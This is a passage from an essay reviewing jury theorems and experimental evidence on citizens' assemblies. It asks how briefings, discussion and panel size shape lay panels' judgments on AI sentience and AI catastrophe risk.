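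Dietrich and List (2004) account for shared evidence mathematically in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If we knew that a defendant was guilty and saw the first ten jurors vote to acquit, we would conclude that the evidence was misleading and that the eleventh juror would probably vote to acquit too. In Condorcet's model, the ten wrong votes would not help predict the eleventh. Dietrich and List instead define a juror's competence as the probability of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, where an ideal observer interprets the evidence perfectly but doesn't know the truth. So when the evidence is misleading, a juror can be right only by misreading it.

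Suppose, for illustration, that a panel's briefing points towards the correct answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise misleads, and that each member reads it correctly with probability 0.55. Each member is then right with probability 0.55 after a good briefing and 0.45 after a misleading one. For a majority of 151 members, those probabilities become 0.89 and 0.11, so the majority is right with probability 0.7 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.11, or about 66%.

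| Members | Majority right, independent errors (p = 0.55) | Majority right, one shared briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 25 | 69% | 58% |
| 151 | 89% | 66% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | just under 70% |

In this example, a panel of any size can't be right more than 70% of the time, because adding members only offsets individual misreadings of the briefing, not errors in the briefing itself. More capable members don't raise the limit either. If each member read the briefing correctly 80% of the time, a panel of 25 would already be right almost 70% of the time, but whenever the briefing was misleading, about 80% of the members would vote for the wrong answer.

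A lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous vote by all 151 members would be wrong 30% of the time. Dietrich and List draw a similar conclusion about criminal trials, where even a unanimous jury of unlimited size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The 75–80% threshold that DemocracyNext recommends for an assembly's proposals thus offers little protection against a misleading briefing. A briefing can mislead even when everyone involved is honest, since a content group might faithfully summarise the research on machine consciousness when most of that research is mistaken.

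### What discussion can add

Panel members talk to each other as well as hearing the briefing. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model discussion as people sharing their evidence and absorbing some of what others share. Discussion is most useful when different members hold different evidence. Two facts that mean little separately may settle a question once the same person knows both, and a member who arrived with weak evidence can gain stronger evidence before voting.

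In their basic model, discussion can't supply evidence that nobody in the group has. In one of their examples, an ideal observer who knew all five independent but noisy sources would be right about 87% of the time, and discussion can't raise a group's accuracy above that. By the same formula, the limit with ten such sources would be 94%. This limit is a particular problem for a panel on language models, because the organisers supply nearly everything members know about how the models work.

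Discussion can even make the majority less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann found that this happens when some evidence is much easier to share or absorb than the rest, because the easy evidence then affects too many votes. It takes a minute to read a transcript of a chatbot begging not to be switched off, but much longer to understand why a system trained on human writing might produce one without feeling anything. A panel could easily finish its discussions with everyone remembering the transcript and only a few people able to give the explanation.

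### Giving parallel panels different briefings

Using several panels, each briefed by a separate team, can raise the limit. Suppose there are three panels of 151, and each briefing has an independent 30% chance of being misleading. The verdict that at least two panels reach would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 69% for a single panel of 453 people who all get the same briefing. The limit for very large panels rises from 70% to 78%. With only two panels, the verdicts would differ about 45% of the time, and the government would then know not to rely on either. When the two panels agreed, they would be right 79% of the time.

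The gain comes from adding both people and briefings. Splitting one panel of about 150 people into three groups of about 50 leaves overall accuracy at roughly 66%, because smaller groups make more errors of their own.

These figures also assume that the briefing teams make independent mistakes, which is optimistic for AI. Two teams would probably read many of the same papers, rely on the same disclosures from AI companies and interview some of the same people. Organisers could make the briefings differ on purpose, for instance by basing one on theories in which the right computation is enough for consciousness and the other on theories in which it isn't. But if the two briefings are designed to point to opposite answers, one of them must point to the wrong answer, and pooling the votes won't bring the result closer to the truth. Comparing the votes under each briefing would still show how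 far the briefing determined the verdict.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping groups separate. In 2015, researchers asked a crowd of almost 10,000 people in Buenos Aires for facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first privately and then in groups of five. *How can we improve democracy?* (2017) reports that dividing a crowd into small deliberating groups can dramatically improve its collective estimates. However, the participants brought their own partial knowledge to the discussion, and the researchers could look up the answers.

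### The luck of the draw

A larger panel does reduce sampling error, which is a separate problem. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, report that the median panel in the OECD's database has 40 members. If 60% of the public supports a policy, about 95% of random samples of 40 will show support between 45% and 75%, a margin of about 15 percentage points. For the 150 people in Birch's panels, the margin is about 8 points. Halving it again would take about 600 people.

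These margins assume an ideal lottery in which everyone invited attends. In the 343 processes for which Spada and Peixoto had usable figures, the median acceptance rate was 4%. If people who accept hold different opinions from those who decline, a larger panel will reproduce that difference more precisely. Balancing the panel on more traits helps only up to a point. Spada and Peixoto calculate that a panel could need 1,250 people to include just one for every combination of five ordinary traits, such as age, income and education.

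The margins also apply only to members' opinions before they meet. Once members have talked for days, their votes are no longer independent, and one persuasive member can move a whole table. Spada and Peixoto distinguish between how well a panel matches the public at the start and how well its final decision matches what the public would decide after the same process. To estimate the second, they would draw one large sample, divide it at random into several independent panels and average the results. They knew of no one who had done this. Averaging would be difficult for assemblies that write their own recommendations, because each would produce a different list. Birch's panels would be easier to combine because they vote on a fixed shortlist.

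### Whether diverse groups outreason experts

Landemore defends lay assemblies with a more ambitious argument, that a group's variety of perspectives matters more to its performance than its members' individual ability. She relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 under the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example in which two different problem solvers do better together than two copies of the better one. Four solutions to a problem, a to d, are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. One person can improve a to b and c to d but gets stuck at b. Another can improve b to c but gets stuck at a and c. From a random starting point, the first person averages 0.75 and the second 0.69. Together they always reach d, because each can carry on where the other is stuck. Two copies of the first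 person would still get stuck at b.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that Hong and Page's theorem has little content. She also found that it was false as first stated, because it fails when two solutions can have the same value. Romaniega argues that Hong and Page assumed most of their conclusion. In their model, nobody makes a solution worse, somebody can always improve on any solution short of the best, and extra copies of the best performer add nothing. The "random" group must also be large enough to contain everyone it needs, generally including the best performer. So when Landemore contrasts a random group with "a bunch of Einsteins", the Einsteins lose because the model treats them as copies of one person who sometimes fails. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, but on assumptions he chose. Other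 researchers have defended Hong and Page, particularly their simulations.

The criticism seems right that the theorem doesn't show that a random group of lay people will outperform a varied group of experts. Landemore needs other evidence for that. It is still plausible that people with different approaches can help each other when they get stuck, but they have to agree on what counts as an improvement, as they do in the model. Members who have already agreed to license certain AI research could well find loopholes in each other's drafts. But if members disagree about whether a chatbot can suffer, they might not even agree on whether a stricter draft is better.

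*The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, which uses a computer simulation, gives reasons for diversity that don't depend on the theorem. Including different subgroups can help a jury when those subgroups have access to different information, and it can make the information discussed less repetitive. A former care-home inspector might know how institutions hide problems from visitors, which would help in designing a licensing scheme. But it is hard to think of a job or background that would let someone know whether a language model feels anything.

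### What this means for the AI questions

There is presumably a correct answer to whether a given AI system is sentient, but no later event will reveal it. A jury's verdicts, by contrast, could in principle be checked against confessions or DNA tests. If a panel votes that a language model cannot suffer, nobody can tell whether each member had a 0.55 or a 0.45 chance of being right, or how likely the briefing was to mislead them. Condorcet's theorem therefore gives no reason to trust a majority on sentience, however large. Birch's decision to keep that question from his panels looks sensible for this reason, although his experts would have the same difficulty, since they also share most of their evidence.

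Whether AI causes a catastrophe will eventually become clear, but too late to be of use to the panel. Even then, a single outcome will be weak evidence of who estimated the risk well. A century without a catastrophe is only about 1.05 times as likely on LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% as on the median researcher's 5%. Forecasters can be scored on nearer events, as in forecasting tournaments, but skill at those may not carry over. The shared briefing is still a problem if members give a percentage instead of a vote. The average of many independent estimates approaches the truth only if the estimates are not biased in one direction. If equal speaking time for the two extremes pulls everyone towards 50%, the average of a thousand members' estimates will be close to 50% too.

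Philosophers dispute whether there is a correct answer about acceptable risk, and if there isn't, Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that this need not mean moral facts independent of human beings. A standard that society had constructed before the panel met would be enough. But few societies have settled how much risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept, which is a large part of the reason for convening a panel.

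If supporters of panels define the correct answer as whatever the whole public would decide after the same process, the benchmark that Spada and Peixoto use, that answer may depend on the briefing. The public might accept a risk after one fair briefing that it would reject after another. More members and more panels would bring the result closer to what the public would decide after the briefing used, but there is a single correct answer only if different fair briefings lead to the same decision.

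## Experiments that separate briefing from discussion

Surveys before and after a mini-public show whether opinions changed but not why, because members get written material, contact with experts and hours of conversation all at once. They also think harder about the subject than they probably ever have, follow it in the news, and know they will soon have to defend a view in front of others.

If members' views changed mainly because of the briefing, whoever chose the speakers and wrote the information kit had most of the influence, but if they changed mainly because of the discussion, the members themselves did. To separate the two effects, researchers need people who received one without the other, or at least a survey partway through. Related experiments keep the discussion the same and vary which experts people hear.

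### Changing the order of the experts

For *Expert hearings in mini-publics* (2022), Leino and colleagues sent postcards in February 2021 to 6,000 randomly chosen residents of Finland, inviting them to discuss the country's measures against COVID-19. Of the 261 people who filled in the first survey, 163 volunteered and 70 completed the event, held on Zoom over two days in March. In the group, 64% had a high level of education, compared with 23% of Finns.

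Leino and colleagues divided the participants into two groups of 35, though they don't describe a random draw. Group A spent the first day with a professor of public law and a sociologist, and the second with two health experts, an epidemiologist and a doctor leading a city's pandemic response. Group B met the same four people in the opposite order, so after one day each group had heard from only one side. The researchers expected the health experts to make people more supportive of restrictions and the other two to make them more critical. They also expected the experts who spoke first to have a more lasting influence.

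Participants received no lectures or briefing papers. They met in groups of six to eight to write questions, and the experts answered them without seeing them in advance, taking about two minutes each. The two pairs of experts gave different impressions. The lawyer and the sociologist were more critical of strict, mandatory measures and stressed basic rights, while the health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules.

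Participants rated how acceptable they found five restrictions, such as closing schools, which produced a score from 0 to 50. On the first day the score rose by 2.40 points in group A, which had heard the lawyer and the sociologist, and by 1.74 in group B, which had heard the health experts. This was the reverse of the prediction, but chance could easily explain so small a gap. By the end the score had risen by 2.74 points in group A and 2.40 in group B. Neither the experts' field nor their order had a systematic effect.

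Even the overall rise may have had nothing to do with the event, because infections were increasing in Finland at the time. The participants' average rose from 36.24 to 38.81, but 131 people who took no part averaged 38.91 on the same scale. Without that comparison, the rise could have been taken as evidence that deliberation made people more cautious.

One opinion did change with the experts. Group B's agreement that the authorities should rely on clear orders instead of recommendations rose by 0.46 points on a five-point scale after the group heard the health experts, then fell by 0.63 after it heard the lawyer and the sociologist. Group A's view hardly changed on either day. The study measured several opinions on several occasions, so this may have been chance. If the effect was real, group B either followed whoever had spoken last or took in an objection that the two health experts had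 left out. Either way, a panel that ended after the first day would have reported a different view.

### What 70 people could reveal

A study that finds no effect is informative only if it would probably have found one. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four out of five such studies would produce a statistically significant result. For two equal groups of n people, the smallest difference that meets this standard is approximately

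(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) standard deviations.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 35 people in each group, the smallest difference detectable at that power is 0.67 standard deviations. On the restrictions score that is 7.7 points, three times as far as participants moved over the weekend.

A study is more sensitive when it compares how much each person changed instead of where each person ended up, because this removes differences that existed beforehand. Based on the published standard errors, the smallest effects the Finnish study could have detected this way were about 5.5 points for the first day's experts and about 4.5 points for the order. Both are still larger than the total shift of 2.57 points. The data are compatible with an order effect of up to about 3 points in one direction or 3.5 in the other.

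Even these figures are optimistic, because people who talk in the same small group influence each other, so 35 of them provide less information than 35 people who never met. If a tenth of the variation in opinion lay between the small groups, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 0.67 to 0.85 standard deviations. Each group of 35 also had only one live session with each pair of experts. A memorable answer or a tired expert would have affected everybody in the session, and calculations based on the number of participants don't account for that.

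If two groups of 35 received different briefings before making a yes-or-no recommendation, the experiment would reliably detect a difference only if support was around one third in one group and two thirds in the other. If 60% of a panel would back a moratorium on certain AI research after one fair briefing and 40% after another, an experiment of this size would have only about a 40% chance of detecting that reversal.

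Leino and colleagues conclude that interactive hearings are not particularly prone to domination by experts, and suggest that participants were less easily led because they asked their own questions. They may be right, but the study had no comparison group that listened to prepared lectures, and it would probably have missed a moderate influence from experts. The study does count against the idea that lay people simply adopt the opinions of the first expert they meet.

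### Reading the papers without attending

In 2011 the We the Citizens project ran a pilot citizens' assembly in Ireland. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) used it to test the effect of information alone. One hundred people attended a weekend of discussion. A second group, who had expressed interest but couldn't commit to the weekend, agreed to receive the same experts' papers on one of the topics, how to close the government's budget deficit, and 101 of them answered a follow-up survey. A third group of about 400 received nothing and answered both the initial and follow-up surveys.

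Among those who attended the weekend, opposition to a property tax fell from 58% to 40%, support for water charges rose from 62% to almost 85%, and opposition to selling state assets rose from 49% to 91%. None of these opinions changed significantly among those who only received the papers, so the weekend appears to account for almost all of the change.

But an average can stay the same while individuals change their views, for example if reading about water charges persuades ten people and puts off ten others. So O'Malley and colleagues also measured how far each person had moved in either direction. The assembly members moved further on seven of eight questions, but the difference was statistically significant only for selling state assets and bringing back student fees. The two experts who addressed the assembly agreed with each other on both of those subjects.

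That detail suggests another explanation for the result. The members had met the experts, listened to them summarise their arguments and asked them questions at the tables, while the comparison group had only their papers. The apparent effect of deliberation could therefore have come from hearing two authoritative people say the same thing in person. Nobody checked whether the people at home had read the papers, and those who gave up a weekend were more interested in politics to begin with. The researchers therefore call the study a quasi-experiment. *Does talking matter?* (2020), the later journal article, again reports evidence of a separate deliberation effect.

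*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) reports an American experiment on immigration reform that used no live experts. The experiment randomly assigned constituents of two US senators to three conditions. Some discussed the issue by text chat in small moderated groups for up to an hour. Others worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in an online questionnaire that made it hard to rush. A control group had access to all the material but could skip it. The analysis covers 402 people, 198 of whom took part in discussions.

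Across 41 questions on matters such as satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and trust, discussion improved scores by 5.8 percentage points relative to the control group, and guided reflection improved them by 3.3 points. Discussion showed no such advantage on a factual quiz, where people who reflected alone scored 7 points above the control group and those who talked scored 4 points above it, a difference that chance could explain. Those who talked were still more likely to believe that they had learnt something or changed their minds.

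The Finnish participants showed a similar mismatch. In group A, 71% reported understanding the subject better by the end, but their average score on a 40-point knowledge test had risen by only 0.12. They already knew a lot, so they had limited room to improve. A panel's report that it feels well informed about AI should therefore not count for much without a test.

Minozzi and colleagues had the advantage of random assignment, though it was imperfect. Discussion required people to turn up at a fixed time, and 32 of those who did never completed the final survey. The researchers used weighting to correct for measurable differences between the groups. They didn't analyse which way opinions on immigration moved, so the experiment can't show whether discussion led people to favour different policies than they would have after reflecting alone.

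### Surveying jurors partway through

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed a single group of twelve jurors through the stages of a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of this to "deliberation within", in which a person weighs the arguments privately and imagines what others would say.

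*Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) describes the same jury in more detail. The jury considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through coastal rainforest where police and protesters had clashed in the 1980s. Over four days the jurors visited the road, questioned technical experts and community representatives, and wrote a report. Their preferences moved considerably closer together as they discounted the symbolic arguments that had dominated the public debate, such as the image of bulldozers ruining a pristine wilderness. Organisers hope a briefing will have this effect, and it would be just as welcome in deliberation about AI, which most people know from films about robots.

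That study had only twelve participants, and its information phase lasted three times as long as its discussion. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) improved on the design in *The importance of context and the effect of information and deliberation*, which studied three Scottish juries on wind farms. Forty-seven people completed the process. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart. On the first, jurors heard a neutral academic, two witnesses in favour of wind power or wind farms, and two against. On the second, they discussed the issue and agreed on principles for deciding where wind farms should go. They answered a questionnaire at the start and end of each day, so the researchers could also measure how their answers changed between the two meetings.

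Across the three juries, most of the change in opinion came on the first Saturday, when support for wind power declined. Opinions hardly changed between the meetings, even though 88% of the jurors had looked for more information. Support fell most in Helensburgh, where a developer was proposing a wind farm and few jurors supported wind power from the start. The only firm supporter there reported feeling like "the only one" throughout.

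Each session had one witness for and one against, yet opinion moved in one direction. Most jurors had started out mildly in favour, so the case against may have been newer to them. The reverse could happen with AI sentience. People who arrive thinking that a chatbot obviously feels nothing have probably never heard a serious argument that it might, so a balanced pair of speakers could make them less sure. This would be a reasonable response to new arguments, but it means that giving both sides equal time doesn't guarantee that they will influence people equally.

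The Queensland and Scottish juries both received information first, when jurors had the most to learn, so a second day of witnesses might have moved them as little as the second day of discussion did. Thompson and colleagues reply that information was also the most influential part of some deliberative polls and Canadian assemblies that held discussion both before and after it.

A harder problem is that jurors may listen more carefully when they know they will have to justify themselves to others. Part of the information's apparent effect would then come from expecting the discussion. Thompson and colleagues accept this, and add that their jurors also talked to each other on the first day, both informally and when they prepared questions in groups. They warn against crediting any one phase too much.

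### Why the results conflict

In the Irish study, discussion changed opinions and information alone had little effect, whereas in the jury study most of the change came from the information phase. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what each study counted as information.

| Study | Counted as information | Counted as discussion | Greater effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodin and Niemeyer | Evidence from witnesses, with time to reflect | The jury's formal discussion | Information |
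| Thompson and colleagues | Live witnesses, questioned by the jurors | A day of talk leading to a joint verdict | Information |
| O'Malley and colleagues | Papers to read at home | A weekend with experts and other members | Discussion |
| Minozzi and colleagues | Videos and text, with guided private reflection | A text chat with other residents | Discussion overall, but not on knowledge |

A live hearing counts as information in the two jury studies and as discussion in the Irish one. If questioning an expert in person changes people's views most, the findings of all three could be correct. That would trouble organisers who worry about capture, because the hearing is also where an expert's confidence and charm can have the most effect. But this explanation is only a guess, since none of these studies separated the hearing from everything else.

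Participants also influence each other. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) studied the small groups of a nationally representative event, recording who said what to whom and how good each argument was. Well-justified arguments that one participant addressed directly to another consistently predicted changes of opinion. He attributes the changes more to persuasion between individuals than to gains in knowledge. This is evidence of the kind of influence deliberation should have, although participants who were already wavering may have attracted more of the arguments.

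Random seating avoids that problem. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, analysed an experiment in which 2,793 Americans sat at randomly assigned tables of about eight in 19 town halls. Because seating was random, a relationship between a person's final views and those of their tablemates could reveal influence. The results pointed to persuasion by argument rather than a drift towards ideological extremes. However, as Thompson and colleagues observe, the study did not separate the effects of discussion from those of information.

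Theory also gives reason to doubt that private reflection could replace discussion. In *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, Landemore and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier defend discussion on the theory that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. On this view, people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe but need others to find the flaws. A juror thinking alone about whether language models can suffer would mostly collect support for her first impression. Discussion should therefore help most where members disagree. This is consistent with Helensburgh, where the jury lacked a range of opinion and several members said the discussions had backed up their existing views.

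### Comparing members with people who also volunteered

None of this would matter much if the people who attend differed from everyone else from the start. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn funded the Good Council, a citizens' assembly on the distribution of wealth. Its 50 members met for six weekends and gave away €25 million. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, compared the members with 305 volunteers whom the lottery had not selected and with a sample of 1,002 people from the general population. Comparing members with unselected volunteers estimates the effect of attending, while comparing those volunteers with the public shows what kind of person comes forward.

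Members clearly learned from attending the council. Slightly over 40% of them chose the correct range when asked how much of Austria's wealth the richest 1% of households own, compared with under 15% of the unselected volunteers. But attending had no effect on support for taxing wealth and inheritances. Support among the unselected volunteers was already 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.76 among the general public, so there was hardly any room for an increase. If Disslbacher and colleagues had compared the members only with the public, they would have found a large difference in support and might have attributed it to the council.

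The members did come to agree on the form of the tax. After the council, 87% of them wanted a wealth tax that exempted the first million euros, and 77% wanted the same exemption for inheritances. The unselected volunteers were much more divided. The million-euro allowance had been on the council's homepage, and it came up repeatedly in the meetings. Members may have found the arguments for it convincing, or they may have settled on it because it was the obvious number. Disslbacher and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of information, discussion and framing.

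A panel on AI could easily do something similar. Its members might keep their general attitude to risk but take a specific figure from the briefing into their recommendation, such as how likely sentience must be before a company needs a licence. Organisers who offer an example threshold should perhaps offer several that are far apart.

The Good Council matched the population on many characteristics, but its volunteers still held unusual views on the subject of the meeting. Comparing members with volunteers who weren't selected shows how the process affected people who volunteer, but not how it would have affected people who ignored the invitation.

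### When experts disagree about the facts

The Finnish experts differed mainly in emphasis. Both pairs thought Finland had done relatively well against the virus, and a participant could believe everything the epidemiologist said about transmission and everything the lawyer said about basic rights, then weigh one against the other. But someone who hears Yampolskiy, who thinks an AI catastrophe is almost certain, and LeCun, who all but rules it out, can't believe both. She has to choose between them, take a position in between or give up on the question, and she has little to go on except how each of them comes across.

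The participants also differed from a likely AI panel. They had lived through a year of the pandemic and scored 32 out of 40 on the knowledge test before the briefing. Most already had a view on school closures. Few people have a settled view on whether a global workspace is enough for consciousness, and experts presumably have more influence over people who are new to a subject. Both differences suggest that experts would influence an AI panel more than they influenced the Finnish one.

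However, experts who openly contradict each other may make people wary, whereas the largest shifts in Ireland came on questions where the two experts agreed. Perhaps a panel that heard Yampolskiy and LeCun would trust neither and keep its original opinions. That would protect it from capture but would hardly make its judgment informed. An AI panel may be more vulnerable to capture when its speakers agree, because two speakers can easily share an opinion that is controversial in their field, and members would have no way of knowing.

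Some questions about AI look like the Finnish one. Suppose a panel assumes that a certain system might be able to suffer, and has to decide whether a licensing scheme is worth its cost. An economist and an animal-welfare lawyer would stress different considerations but accept most of the same facts. Birch wants to give citizens this kind of question. The Finnish result modestly supports his proposal, but it gives almost no support for using a panel to decide how likely a catastrophe is.

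### Testing two briefings on AI

None of these studies had comparable groups hear different experts. A newer experiment doesn't vary the experts either, but it separates the effects of information, reflection and discussion more cleanly. *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change* (Tabero, Maier and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of this online experiment on voting rights for non-citizens in the UK. Some participants receive information and some don't, and within each group people either reflect on arguments by themselves, discuss them by live text, or do neither. This should show whether information affects people differently when they can discuss it. An earlier German study with a similar design found that responding to arguments clarified people's opinions without changing them.

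A trial could randomly assign participants to one of two fair briefings on AI, both approved by specialists from several camps. Detecting a reversal from 60% support under one briefing to 40% under the other, with 80% power, would take nearly 100 people per briefing, or roughly 150 after allowing for the influence of small groups on their members. The total of about 300 is twice the size of one of Birch's panels. Running the trial over six days would be expensive, but holding it over a single weekend would be much less expensive.

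The number of sessions matters as well as the number of people. If all 150 people with the same briefing attended one live hearing, researchers could not separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of that particular hearing. Organisers could hold several hearings for each briefing, with different speakers making the same case. They could also use recorded presentations, which stay the same every time. Participants would then lose the chance to ask their own questions, which may be what protected the Finns from undue influence. A trial with enough people could test this by including both live and recorded presentations.

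Transcripts would help explain a difference between the briefings. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses a language model to label every statement in a deliberation named Shaping Our Future by the position it takes, how well the participant justifies it and whether it adds anything new. It then relates these labels to how each group's opinions shifted. In an AI trial, the same method could show whether members mostly repeated the speakers' arguments or produced objections of their own. Human coders would need to check a sample, since a language model might be biased when judging arguments about whether language models can suffer.

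## Before-and-after studies of how opinions shift

Few researchers have compared rival briefings. Most have asked people the same questions before and after they deliberated, which is the standard method of a deliberative poll. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without taking part in the event. Subtracting the control group's change removes the effects of the news and of being asked twice, leaving the effect of the whole event. Most polls can't separate the effect of discussion from that of information, because they lack an information-only group like the one O'Malley and colleagues used in Ireland.

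### Net and gross change

Net change is the movement of a group's average opinion. Gross change is the average distance that individuals moved, whatever the direction. Suppose 100 people say, before and after deliberating, whether companies should need a licence for research that might create sentient AI. These numbers are invented:

| | Support after | Undecided after | Oppose after | Total before |
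|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support before | 25 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Undecided before | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Oppose before | 10 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| Total after | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

If opposition counts as 0, indecision as 0.5 and support as 1, the average is 0.5 both before and after the event, so the net change is zero. But 40 of the 100 people changed their answer, 20 by switching sides and 20 by moving into or out of indecision. The gross change is (20 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 100, or 0.3. Anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that the event had made no difference.

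Real polls show a weaker version of the same pattern. Across 21 deliberative polls, the average net change was about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the average gross change was about 20.

Gross change exaggerates persuasion because people often answer the same question differently on different days. Someone with no firm view on licensing might choose 4 out of 10 in March and 6 in May without having thought about it since. These shifts tend to cancel out in the average, but each one adds to gross change, so gross change is hard to interpret without a control group.

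### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts with opposing views. They and a control group of 844 rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. On 26 of the proposals, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other.

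Some of the shifts were large, while opinions in the control group hardly changed. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23% to 62%. Among Democrats, support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%, and support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%.

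The two parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 the shift was significant after allowing for the control group. Of the 21 less polarised proposals, the parties moved significantly closer on only five. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

People who started at either end of the scale, at 0 or 10, moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. This alone would prove little, because they could move in only one direction. But the gap between the two groups also narrowed significantly more than it did among comparable controls.

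Members of both parties gave up positions that their own side favoured, which suggests that people can rethink an issue even after their party has taken a side. Some had recognisable reasons, such as Democrats' worries about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different living costs.

It is harder to say whether the new opinions were better informed. On immigration, nearly all the movement was towards more sympathy for immigrants and refugees. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. These accounts may have given the others relevant knowledge, or made it awkward to argue for deportation. Everyone also received the same briefing, so the poll can't show whether another fair briefing would have moved people as far, or in the same direction.

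### Like-minded groups in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which discussion had a very different effect. The 63 participants were in separate groups from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Every group discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

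The most obvious difference from Dallas is who took part. Fishkin and colleagues summarise two explanations Cass Sunstein has given for why groups become more extreme. When most members lean one way, most of the arguments they can think of do too, so each member hears new reasons for the view they already hold and few against it. Members also compare themselves with one another and adjust their opinions to fit in.

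Deliberative polls are designed to weaken both effects. The briefing gives arguments for and against every proposal, and moderators try to make sure that each group covers them. To reduce the pressure to fit in, groups don't take a show of hands, and final answers are confidential. Each of these safeguards could explain part of the contrast, as could the mixture of people, but the two events differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which mattered most.

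America in One Room is also consistent with the Colorado result. A table with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans will often have an average opinion near the middle, with no majority side for discussion to make more extreme, so Sunstein's explanation would predict little polarisation there.

Random seating produces a mixed table only if the public is divided. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 66% of US adults wanted immediate regulation of AI systems with subjective experience. At a table of eight people drawn at random from that public, there is about a 45% chance that at least six want such regulation. An AI panel with random seating could therefore have something like a Boulder group at almost half its tables. Organisers could instead use the first questionnaire to spread the minority across the tables, although that might leave some tables with a single dissenter.

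### Do groups converge, polarise or follow the advantaged?

A single event might be unusual, so researchers who work on deliberative polling pooled data from 21 polls in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls included 372 small groups, each of which discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three changes that critics of deliberation fear.

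| Feared change | Measure | How often it happened | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Fall in the standard deviation of the group's opinions | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | Movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | Movement of the group's average towards the starting average of its advantaged members | 44.7–48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

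A negative number means the opposite happened on average. Domination has a range of results because "advantaged" can mean male, better educated, richer or all three.

All three effects are tiny. In a group of 20 people spread widely over the scale, homogenisation would reach 0.015 if just two people at opposite ends moved a tenth of the scale inwards. The researchers argue that social pressure would regularly produce all three changes, and that the participants must therefore mostly have been weighing the policies' merits.

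That is good evidence against strong pressure within the small groups, but weak evidence against expert capture. If a hall is evenly divided on licensing AI research, a charismatic speaker could move everyone 0.1 towards opposing it without affecting any of the three measures. The spread of opinion within each group would stay the same, so there would be no homogenisation. Groups that started out opposed would become more extreme and those that started in favour would become more moderate, so the polarisation would cancel out. Domination would also cancel out if the advantaged members were as often on one side of their group as on the other.

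The researchers also looked only at advantages of gender, education and income. In a group discussing language models, someone who works in software might have the most influence.

### Learning or pressure

When a group converges, its members may have corrected the mistakes that divided them. If half of a panel believes that companies write every sentence a chatbot can produce, and the other half believes that a chatbot remembers every user, explaining how the systems work could bring the two halves together. But a group could also converge because the dissenters got tired of being outnumbered, and the final figures might be the same in both cases.

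Learning can also increase disagreement. Many members of a panel on AI sentience will probably start near the middle of the scale because they have never considered the question. As they learn more, some may become convinced that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and others that only living things can feel. They would then disagree more than before but have better reasons for their views.

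*Beyond Polarization* looks for another clue, which it calls opinion mixing. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, the ranking of members from most opposed to most supportive doesn't change. That is what simple conformity might look like. If some former sceptics end up more supportive than some former supporters, individuals have presumably responded to the arguments in their own ways. Kendall's τ measures how far the ranking survives. For every possible pair of people,

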